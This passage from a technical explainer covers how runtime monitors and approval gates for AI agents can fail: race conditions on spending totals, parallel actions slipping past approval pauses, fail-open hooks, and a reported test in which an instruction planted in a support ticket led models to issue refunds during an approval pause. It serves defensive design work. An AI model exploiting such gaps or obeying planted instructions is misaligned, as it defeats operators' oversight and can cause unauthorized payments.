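| 3 | 0 + 60 is within 100, so it allows the refund | | 0 |
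| 4 | | 0 + 60 is within 100, so it allows the refund | 0 |
| 5 | Stores T = 60 | | 60 |
| 6 | | Stores T = 60 | 60 |

The company has now paid $120, but its record shows $60. A later request for $40 would also pass, bringing the payout to $160. The rule is correct and nobody has tampered with T, but each check used a total that was about to go out of date.

The remedy is to read, compare and update T in one atomic step, which means that no other check can come between the parts:

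```
reserve(A), for one request at a time:
  if A > 0 and T + A <= 100:  T becomes T + A, and the refund may start
  otherwise:                  refuse, and T stays as it was
```

Whichever request comes first raises T to $60. The other would bring T to $120, so the monitor refuses it. Only the decisions have to happen one at a time. Two refunds of $50 would both get a reservation, and the payment provider could then process them in parallel.

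Several designs work this way. *AESP* (2026), a payment protocol for agents, checks the limits and reserves the amount with no other request in between. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026) describes a gateway that limits an agent's use of models and tools. The gateway reserves the largest amount a model call could use and saves the reservation before sending the call on. *Agent libOS* (2026) distinguishes a reservation from a "preflight" check. The check rejects an operation that can't fit the budget but sets nothing aside, so on its own it would let both $60 refunds through.

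Running the tools one at a time doesn't enforce a limit if the checks have already finished. The harness in *Agentao* (2026) first checks permissions, then runs independent calls in parallel and calls to the same tool instance one at a time. The two refunds would therefore reach the payment provider one after the other, but the limit would hold only if the permission check had also reserved the money.

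Khan (2026) found the same problem in agents' spending on model calls in *Token Budgets*. He collected 63 confirmed cases of overspending from public reports about 21 agent projects. In 11 of them, a parent agent shared one budget among child agents working in parallel. When he reproduced this pattern in Python without a lock, the agents overspent in all 30 runs. Three versions written more carefully, including a Python counter with a proper lock, never overspent in 30 runs each. The 63 cases can't show how common the fault is, because Khan searched for reports of overspending.

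### Where the record is and when it changes

The collision can happen wherever the company keeps T:

| Where the check runs | Where T can be | How two checks can collide | What the record lacks |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Callback in the harness's process | Variable | Two tasks take turns in one process | Refunds through other harnesses |
| Command hook | File or local service | Two hook processes open the same file | Refunds through harnesses that don't share it |
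| Gateway | Session history | Two requests arrive together, perhaps at different copies of the gateway | Refunds that avoid the gateway |
| Kernel monitor | Table in kernel memory | Two processors update the same entry | Refund amounts, and events on other machines |

A single-threaded program has this problem too. If a callback reads T, waits for another service to respond and then stores the new total, a second callback can run during the wait.

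Calls take time, so the monitor also has to record each event at the right moment. It should record an event that uses up or withdraws a permission before the event can do harm. For example, a look-up withdraws the permission to mail outsiders, so the state has to change to READ before the agent receives the customer's record. Otherwise the agent could mail the record out first.

An event that grants a permission should count only once it has succeeded, and its start time can also matter. ActPlane's example rule allows a commit only if pytest has succeeded since the last edit. Suppose a sub-agent edits util.py while pytest is running. If the monitor records the test run at the time it finished, the edit appears to come before the test and the rule allows the commit, even though pytest may have tested the old file.

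A company that uses reservations also has to decide what to do when a refund fails. The payment provider's answer may get lost after the money has moved, so returning the $60 to the allowance could let the agent pay twice. *Agent libOS* releases a reservation if the operation certainly never started. If the outcome is unclear and there is no better measurement, it charges the maximum. *AESP* keeps the reservation once a signed payment has left the component that signs it, because the agent could still submit that payment. This is safe for the company, but a refund that never arrived may use up part of a customer's allowance until somebody corrects the total.

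### Approval pauses that don't stop parallel actions

Human approval depends on history too, because the monitor has to remember which actions are waiting, which ones a person has rejected and which runs somebody has cancelled. *Stop Means Stop*, also by Khan, tests whether agent frameworks handle this correctly. It sets out four conditions that an operator would probably expect to hold:

- **Approval:** while a run waits for a decision, none of its actions that are subject to approval takes effect.
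- **Rejection:** a rejected action never takes effect.
- **Resumption:** each action takes effect at most once, even if the framework repeats part of the run.
- **Cancellation and timeout:** once the framework has reported that a run has stopped, no further action from it takes effect.

No vendor promises to meet all of these conditions. The paper infers them from the features' names and documentation, and it calls a failure to meet one a mismatch with expectations, not necessarily a bug.

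The tests use small workflows without a model. The main one puts an approval request and an action with an outside effect in parallel branches of the same step, and a log records when the action happens.

| Framework | Parallel action happens during the approval pause | Earlier action repeats on resumption | Action happens after cancellation | Action happens after a timeout |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
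| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| CrewAI | Has no approval before a tool runs | Not tested | Yes | Yes, and the caller has to wait for it |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All five frameworks that can request approval before an action let the parallel action proceed. In the Python frameworks, the failures after cancellation occurred when the tool ran on a separate thread, which the framework couldn't interrupt. The three frameworks that didn't repeat actions had recorded the completed work.

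Suppose the company requires approval for refunds above $50. In one turn, the model outputs a call to issue a $60 refund and another to send the accounts department a message to book it. The refund waits for a reviewer while the message goes out. If the reviewer then rejects the refund, the accounts will include a refund that was never paid.

A faster reviewer wouldn't prevent this, because LangGraph finishes the current step before it returns control to anyone who could decide. In 1,000 randomly generated LangGraph workflows, all 577 actions in the same step as the approval request happened during the pause, and none of the 694 later actions did.

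Temporal, a workflow engine that keeps a journal of completed work, avoided the repeated actions but also let the parallel action proceed. Its documentation doesn't suggest that waiting in one branch pauses the others.

### How often models cause the problem

The problem arises only if a model requests the relevant calls together. *Stop Means Stop* tests four models on LangGraph with three tasks likely to produce such requests. An action went ahead during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. GPT-4o accounts for 133 of these, Llama 3.3 70B for 56, Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 26 and a DeepSeek model for none.

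Every run in which the model made such a request leaked. This adds little to the earlier tests, because the workflow put the approval request and the consequential action in parallel branches, and LangGraph was already known to run both. The new finding is that the models differed widely in how often they requested the calls together on these tasks.

The paper also examines 431 turns with tool calls from τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated retail and airline customer service. On these ordinary tasks, GPT-4o and Claude often looked up several things in parallel but usually made changes one at a time. None of the 71 turns with an action that would need approval also contained a harmless look-up. GPT-4o requested two or more changes together in 9 of its 52 such turns, and Claude never did.

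The task seems to matter as much as the model. On five other tasks that each called for two independent actions, such as deploying a program and notifying a team, GPT-4o requested both in one turn in all 500 runs. Khan chose these tasks because they involve two actions, but tasks like this aren't unusual. In τ-bench, the reference solutions for 45 of 115 retail tasks and 15 of 50 airline tasks include at least two changes.

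An attacker can also trigger the problem. In one test, a support ticket contained a planted instruction to issue a refund. The model requested the refund alongside look-ups 121 times in 400 runs across four models, and each time the refund went through during the approval pause. GPT-4o made 95 of those requests.

There is less evidence from actual use. A search of public issue trackers found 13 relevant incidents: five about approvals in parallel branches, six about repeated work and two about cancellation. None of the reports describes an action that took effect while somebody was still deciding whether to allow it. Operators might not notice such a case, so these reports can't show how often it happens.

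### SoundGate

*Stop Means Stop* proposes an external program called SoundGate to enforce the four conditions. A short wrapper around each tool asks SoundGate for permission and performs the action only if the answer is "release". Each request identifies the run, gives the action a key such as "refund:A-1093", and states whether the action needs approval. SoundGate handles one request at a time:

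1. If somebody has cancelled the run, it refuses. A tool that is still working may finish its computation, but it can't act on the result.
2. If it has already released this key in this run, it refuses the repetition.
3. If a person has rejected the action, it refuses.
4. If the action needs approval, it holds the action until a person decides.
5. Otherwise it releases the action.

When the paper's 1,200 live runs were repeated with SoundGate, no action went ahead during a pause. SoundGate also released all 20 legitimate changes in a small τ-bench trial in which every action received immediate approval.

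But SoundGate doesn't pause the whole run. If the company marks only refunds as needing approval, SoundGate will release the message to the accounts department while the refund waits. To stop the message, the company has to mark it as well. Part of the improvement in the tests therefore comes from requiring approval for the parallel action too, and a harness that allowed this for every tool might achieve the same in simple cases.

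SoundGate identifies repeated requests by their key, so it doesn't recognise a repeat that arrives with a new one. If two separate refunds for order A-1093 use the same key, it refuses the second even if the customer is entitled to it. SoundGate also keeps no running total, so the $100 limit needs a separate check. Other refunds may go through while one waits for approval, so that check should either reserve the money before the wait or recheck the total after it.

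The paper uses a proof tool called Verus to check a model of SoundGate's decision logic that closely follows the program's code. Another tool explores every possible order of requests for small numbers of runs and keys, up to about 75 million states, and a further proof extends the result to any number of runs and keys. The paper also compares the model with the actual program over 12 million random operations and finds no difference. A separate tool tries the possible interleavings of two threads in the program.

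This work exposed two bugs, one of which let SoundGate release the same action twice if the wrapper resubmitted a held action without the approval requirement. The verification doesn't prove the whole program correct, and SoundGate still relies on unverified network code, standard libraries and the operating system.

More importantly, the guarantee depends on complete mediation. A tool without the wrapper can act during a pause, or after a rejection or cancellation. The network restriction described earlier blocks only actions that need the network, so the paper adds kernel restrictions on files and local communication.

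### Does atomicity need a separate process?

SoundGate runs outside the harness, but the argument for it in *Stop Means Stop* doesn't require that. According to the paper, a framework with parallel branches has three choices. It can make the other actions wait for the approval, let them happen during the pause, or check every action with a component that the step's schedule doesn't control. That component could be part of the framework. The paper's reasons for making it external are practical. A company can use an external component with several frameworks and doesn't have to wait for each of them to fix the problem.

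*Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) is a useful test case because its design divides the work between two processes. A Python program translates the policy, runs the tools and reports their results. A separate process keeps the security state and makes the decisions, using code written in the proof language Lean.

Every action needs a permission from the user's list and another from the application's list, and each permission can limit the number of uses. For each proposed call, the monitor does the following:

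1. In each list, it finds the first matching permission with a use left and provisionally reserves that use.
2. If either list has none, or another check fails, it discards the reservations and blocks the call.
3. Otherwise it makes both charges permanent, and only then does the Python program run the tool.
4. It processes the tool's result before the agent can use it.

A failed call still counts against the limit. Dyad, an open-source app builder that Shivakumar and colleagues examined, instead returns the quota when a message fails.

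The proofs show that no permission exceeds its limit, but they assume that calls come one at a time. A lock enforces this by making each call wait until the monitor has processed the previous result. The atomicity therefore comes from the lock and the order of the steps, not from the boundary between processes. Khan's locked Python counter supports this, since it stayed within the budget without a separate process.

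The boundary doesn't add much protection against tampering here either. Shivakumar and colleagues trust the Python program to run exactly the call Lean approved, and they acknowledge their interface doesn't isolate arbitrary Python code. But putting the decisions in Lean means the proofs apply to functions the monitor actually runs.

Agenra's lock also blocks more parallel calls than the refund limit requires. A slow payment would delay an unrelated look-up, whereas a monitor that reserves the money and then releases the lock would delay only other decisions. Agenra's limits count uses, so it could allow one refund of up to $100 per session but couldn't add up the amounts of several refunds.

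So a single harness can apply the $100 limit safely with a callback, a variable and a lock, as long as no untrusted code can reach them. Command hooks, which run as separate processes, need a lock on the shared file, a database that can check and update T in one transaction, or a small service that does the same. A separate process is needed when several processes must share the record and have no other way to coordinate, or when the agent could tamper with the record.

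### Changing a rule that has a history

Shivakumar and colleagues also show that loosening a rule can block work that used to succeed. Suppose the first permission allows one refund for order B and the second allows one for order A. The agent can refund A and then B. If the first permission is extended to cover either order, the refund for A uses it up because it comes first in the list, and the remaining permission doesn't cover B. The agent can no longer refund A and then B, but it can now refund A twice.

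Checking individual requests wouldn't reveal the fault, because each refund still passes on its own. Agenra compares the old and new lists and tries to prove that every sequence the old list allowed will still work. Of 51 changes that the researchers wrote, it certified all 21 that preserved the old sequences and none of the 30 that didn't. Certification doesn't show that the new rule is safe. For example, raising the limit on sending a report from one to two preserves every old sequence but also allows a second copy to go out.

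### Sessions across several agents and machines

If the support agent starts two billing sub-agents and each has its own T, they can refund $200 between them. The company can avoid this by splitting the allowance into $50 for each. The sub-agents then need no shared record, but neither can issue a $60 refund, even if the other has refunded nothing. *Agent libOS* instead counts each operation against the process that performs it and all the processes above it. A refund by a sub-agent would therefore also count against the main agent's limit.

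When the agents run on different machines, they need a shared record on the network or a way to send the state along with the work. A gateway is a natural place for a shared record. If the company runs several copies of the gateway, it can send all requests from one session to the same copy. SoundGate allows this because it stores everything by run, and its decisions about one run never depend on another. Dividing requests by session wouldn't work for a limit that covers all of a customer's refunds, since two of the customer's sessions might be on different copies. The company would have to divide the requests by customer instead.

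If a session stays on one copy, its record has to survive that copy's failure. SoundGate can save each release, rejection and cancellation to disk before it answers. It can also run as three copies that agree on every operation before answering. In one test, Khan stopped the leading copy, and its successor still refused to repeat an action that the stopped copy had released. The verification does not cover the protocol that keeps the copies in agreement.

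*SafePar* (Grewal, Godfrey and colleagues, 2026) shows how to check some rules without a central record. The system monitors web applications made up of many small services. A proxy beside each service checks its incoming and outgoing calls, and the monitor's state travels with the requests in HTTP headers. When a service makes several calls in parallel, each branch continues with its own state, and the caller's proxy combines the states when the branches return.

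In the main example, a service may delete a production database only after it has logged the request and at least two of three reviewers have approved it. The reviewers receive the request in parallel, and the order of their answers doesn't matter. The proxies therefore only have to check that the logging came before the reviews and count the approvals. They don't have to agree on a single order of events.

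The $100 limit is different because one refund has to affect the decision about another while both are in progress. If two branches each started with T = 0 and issued a $60 refund, the proxy would calculate the $120 total only when it combined their states, after both refunds had been paid. For a limit like this, the branches have to reserve amounts from a shared total or receive separate allowances before they start.

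## Delay, failure and upkeep

Around 2000, one reason to merge a monitor into the program, or inline it, was that a separate monitor took extra time. Inlining could also slow programs. Erlingsson and Schneider timed three x86 programs after their rewriter, SASI, had added the memory checks that protect an inlined monitor. The programs took 1.36, 1.65 and 3.64 times as long as the originals. The slowest used memory heavily, and SASI put a check before each indirect memory access. Java's type safety made those memory checks unnecessary, and SASI's version of the standard Java security checks was not measurably slower than Sun's own. None of these tests included a monitor in a separate address space, so they don't show how much time inlining saved.

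SASI ran its checks before single machine instructions, whereas a check on an agent runs before a tool call, which the model may have taken seconds to write.

### What a check costs now

Applying a fixed rule takes very little time. In a local prototype described in *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026), a policy decision took 0.016 ms on average. Getting a request to the checker and looking up the facts the rule needs usually take longer. In *Prompts Don't Protect*, Uppala (2026) timed a proxy that filters the list of tools an agent receives. The median request took 1.5 ms, of which a database query took 1.4 ms and applying the access rules took about 0.05 ms.

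SoundGate, the external program that holds actions until a person approves them, adds about 1 ms to each change an agent makes, according to *Stop Means Stop*. It can save and answer about 12,000 requests per second on one machine. That is enough for 24,000 agents if each makes a call every 2 seconds, or 120,000 if each makes one every 10 seconds, provided the calls don't arrive in bursts.

*Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway in production at the payments company PayPal. The gateway handles requests to models, not tool calls, but it similarly authenticates the caller, applies policies and adds the provider's credential. In a benchmark with about 2,260 requests per second, it added a median delay of 4 ms, and at most 11 ms for 99% of requests. The benchmark used a simulated model provider and covered only the core steps,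 so a gateway with more rules could be slower.

Network distance can add more delay than the gateway's own processing. *MCP Server Architecture Patterns for LLM-Integrated Applications* (2026) reports 0.01 ms for a message over local pipes and 0.39 ms over HTTP on the same machine. Using assumed network delays, it estimates about 30 ms for a remote server in the same region and 62 ms if the message goes through a remote proxy first, so the extra hop adds about 32 ms.

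A hook inside the harness isn't necessarily faster than a mediator outside it. A command hook starts a new program for every call, and *Cartograph* (2026) reports that starting a Python tool server through the launcher uv takes about 400 ms. A hook launched the same way could add a hundred times as much delay as PayPal's gateway. A function in the harness's process would avoid the start-up time. Claude Code's optional condition on the arguments also reduces the delay, because the harness starts the hook only for calls that match.

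Asking a language model is slower still. Sending every decision to AgentBouncer's arbiter would take about 3.2 seconds per decision, based on Joos and Pradel's time estimate.

### Fifty tool calls

Suppose an agent makes 50 tool calls, one per model turn. Zheng and colleagues put a turn at 2 to 10 seconds, so the model alone takes 100 to 500 seconds. A check that takes 1 ms adds 50 ms to that:

```
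50 × 0.001 s  =  0.05 s
0.05 / 500    =  0.01%
0.05 / 100    =  0.05%
```

The same calculation for the other checks gives:

| Check before each call | Added per call | Added over 50 calls | Share of model time |
| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| Fixed rule in a running process | 0.016 ms | 0.8 ms | Under 0.001% |
| SoundGate | 1 ms | 0.05 s | 0.01–0.05% |
| PayPal's gateway, median | 4 ms | 0.2 s | 0.04–0.2% |
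| Extra remote hop, estimated | 32 ms | 1.6 s | 0.3–1.6% |
| Hook that starts Python through uv | 400 ms | 20 s | 4–20% |
| Question to a fast model | 2 s | 100 s | 20–100% |

If the model requests several calls in one turn, the model time per call falls and the shares rise, but the order stays the same.

Delay therefore depends far more on whether a fixed rule or a model makes the decision than on whether the check runs in a hook or a gateway. A company that moves its refund rule from an in-process callback to a nearby gateway adds milliseconds. If it replaces the rule with a question to a model, the session can take twice as long, wherever the check runs. Model-based checks are practical only if simpler rules settle most cases first, as in AgentBouncer.

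A gateway's other functions can add more delay than its checks. *GatewayBench* (2026) compares MCP gateways that pass on every tool's description with gateways that let the model search for tools in stages. The average tool call took about 0.6 seconds through the gateways that pass on every description, and 0.1 to 0.2 seconds through two of the staged gateways. A third staged gateway, Enkrypt, took 2.6 seconds per call with a small set of tools and 5.4 seconds with a large one, because its search functions returned long lists on every call.

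### Where milliseconds still matter

The old argument about speed still applies when a monitor checks many small operations. AgentBouncer makes 28,167 decisions per task. If these came one after another, they would add 28 seconds at 1 ms each, and almost two minutes at the 4 ms that PayPal's gateway takes. Such checks need to run in the kernel or in the program's own process.

With 32 rules loaded, ActPlane's kernel checks added 1.9% to the time taken to replay 68 tool actions and 6.5% to the time taken to build the Linux kernel. The build slowed more because it constantly starts programs and reads and writes files. With 100 rules, the overhead was at most 8.4%. No rule was violated in these tests, so the figures don't include the time taken to handle a refusal.

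| Operation | Without ActPlane | 1 rule | 32 rules | 100 rules |
| :- | -: | -: | -: | -: |
| Open a file | 0.58 µs | 1.24 µs | 6.92 µs | 13.40 µs |
| Write to a file | 0.27 µs | 0.78 µs | 0.79 µs | 0.84 µs |
| Connect to an address | 0.58 µs | 0.61 µs | 1.98 µs | 3.17 µs |
| Start a program | 248 µs | 264 µs | 315 µs | 317 µs |

With 100 rules, opening a file takes 23 times as long, but 1,000 file opens add only about 13 ms. Zheng and colleagues say the overhead of a whole tool call is five to six orders of magnitude smaller than a model turn, or at most about 100 µs. That estimate seems too low for a tool call that starts a compiler and opens a thousand files, but even 13 ms is less than 1% of a two-second turn.

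Delay also matters when no model runs between calls. *Enforcing Application-Layer Policies in eBPF* (2026) measured a test application made up of small services, in which the proxy Envoy accounted for 3.4 ms of an average 7.2 ms per request. An agent might similarly write a script that makes 1,000 tool calls in a loop. At 4 ms per call, the gateway would add 4 seconds to a script that might otherwise take only slightly longer than that.

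### When a hook fails

If a check crashes or doesn't answer, the enforcement point must either refuse the action, which engineers call failing closed, or let it go ahead. This choice hardly arose in SASI's design, because the check's instructions ran just before the instruction they guarded, and a crash in the check would normally have stopped the program.

Claude Code usually lets an action go ahead when the hook checking it fails. A command hook reports its outcome partly through its exit code, the number a program returns when it ends. According to Anthropic, code 0 means success and code 2 blocks the call. The Prompt Shelf, a guide for users of programming agents, quotes a warning from the official documentation that code 1 does not block the call, although Unix programs conventionally use it to report failure.

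This can defeat the refund rule without an attack. Suppose the refund hook is a Python script, and a clean-up job has deleted the file that holds the refund total T. The script can't open the file, doesn't handle the error, and exits with code 1. Claude Code treats this as a warning and applies its ordinary permission rules. If those allow refunds, the agent can refund any amount until somebody notices.

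A script that catches every error and returns code 2 still doesn't help if the harness can't start it, for example because an update has removed Python. For such cases, an operator can set Claude Code's onFailure option to "block" on command hooks and web hooks. The option requires version 2.1.295 or later, so the company also has to know which version each machine runs.

Web hooks have the same default. *claude code hooks*, a third-party summary of the documentation from March 2026, lists error replies, failed connections and timeouts as events that don't block the action, and gives a default timeout of 600 seconds. With those settings, if a policy server accepted connections but never answered, a refund would wait ten minutes and then go through unchecked.

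### When a gateway fails

If the gateway has the only key to the payment provider and goes down, no refund can take place. The system fails closed without anyone having configured it to. The company still has to decide what the gateway should do when one of the services it relies on fails. Sasidharan and colleagues answered this separately for each part of PayPal's gateway:

| What fails | What the gateway does |
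| :- | :- |
| Service that authenticates callers and applies policy | Rejects the request |
| Evaluation of an access rule | Denies access |
| Evaluation of a spending rule | Denies the request if the rule is in force, and only logs the error if the rule is on trial |
| Check for sensitive data | Does not send the request |
| Loading of a new policy | Keeps the last version that worked |
| Policy or configuration at start-up | Refuses to start |
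| Collection of usage statistics | Continues as normal |

They reason that a rule isn't really a rule if it silently stops applying during an outage, but that an outage in the statistics shouldn't stop anyone's work. Keeping the last working policy is a compromise, because if the company lowers the refund limit from $100 to $50 and the update doesn't load, refunds continue under the old limit. PayPal's administrators can at least detect this, because the system reports the saved and enforced versions separately.

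Failing closed makes every user depend on the gateway's reliability. PayPal reports 99.999% availability, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year. A gateway with 99.9% availability would be down for almost nine hours a year. Failing closed is probably still the right choice for refunds, since an employee can issue an urgent one by hand. Letting refunds through unchecked when the policy service is down would also give an attacker a reason to overload it.

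Letting seemingly harmless calls continue during an outage can defeat the support agent's mail rule. Suppose the service that stores the session's history is down and the company still permits look-ups. The agent reads a customer record, but the session's state stays at NOT READ, so the agent can mail the record to anyone when the service returns. To prevent this, the company has to refuse look-ups during the outage as well, or ban outside mail for the rest of any session that was open during it.

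A kernel monitor can fail before it has checked anything. *Agent-Warden* (2026) lists what an eBPF program needs in order to run: a hook that the kernel supports, acceptance by the kernel's verifier, and a loader with sufficient rights. If any of these is missing, the program doesn't load and the machine works normally without it. The program that launches the agent should therefore start the agent only after confirming that the monitor is active, ideally by attempting an action that the monitor must refuse.

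### Keeping hooks up to date

Developers have to revisit their hooks whenever a framework changes, which happens often. *Stop Means Stop* notes that Microsoft Agent Framework, released in April 2026, replaces both AutoGen and Semantic Kernel. A company with hooks for either has to write new ones when it moves to the new framework.

Small changes can switch off a hook without causing an error. If the company's hook applies to the tool named "mcp__support__refund" and a developer renames the tool, the harness stops running the hook for it. A gateway that refuses every call without a matching "permit" rule would instead block refunds after the rename, and complaints would soon reveal the problem.

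Whether a hook works also depends on where the agent runs. Anthropic states that Claude Code's cloud sessions don't read the settings in a user's home directory, so a hook installed there works on the user's own computer but not in the cloud. Centrally managed settings reduce this problem, though a company that uses them still has to check that they reach every environment its staff use.

The company has to update every machine that stores a copy of a rule when it changes that rule, unless its hooks consult a shared policy service. PayPal's gateway distributes its rules as numbered bundles, which each instance of the gateway fetches and loads while running. Administrators first try a new rule on real traffic without enforcing it. Only platform administrators can approve a business unit's change to a spending cap, and nobody can approve their own change.

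### Keeping kernel monitors and gateways up to date

A kernel monitor needs no integration with each framework for its basic checks, but it depends on the version of Linux, because the kernel has to support the monitor's hooks. Zheng and colleagues report testing ActPlane only on Linux 6.15. Yang and colleagues explain that another mechanism, Syscall User Dispatch, exists only in newer kernels. The older filter seccomp runs on more kernels, but by itself it can't read a file's path, because the system call passes only the path's location in memory. An operator who updates the kernel should retest the monitor before letting agents back onto the machine.

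In Zheng and colleagues' study, a model wrote kernel rules for about 3 cents per policy, compared with an estimated $11 for an engineer's time. People still have to review the rules, and to revise them when a project changes its test command or moves its files.

With a gateway, most of the upkeep falls on one team. PayPal's data, control and identity services have about 52,000 lines of code, plus 35,000 lines of tests. Much of that handles model formats and budgets that a tool gateway wouldn't need. A company can buy a gateway instead of building one, but in both cases someone has to run it around the clock and upgrade it without interrupting the agents. To replace a copy that is carrying voice calls, PayPal stops sending it new connections and gives the existing ones up to an hour to finish.

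The gateway also remains the shared point of failure that Security Boulevard objected to. Running several copies in different regions protects against a broken machine but not against a bad rule, because every copy loads the same rule.
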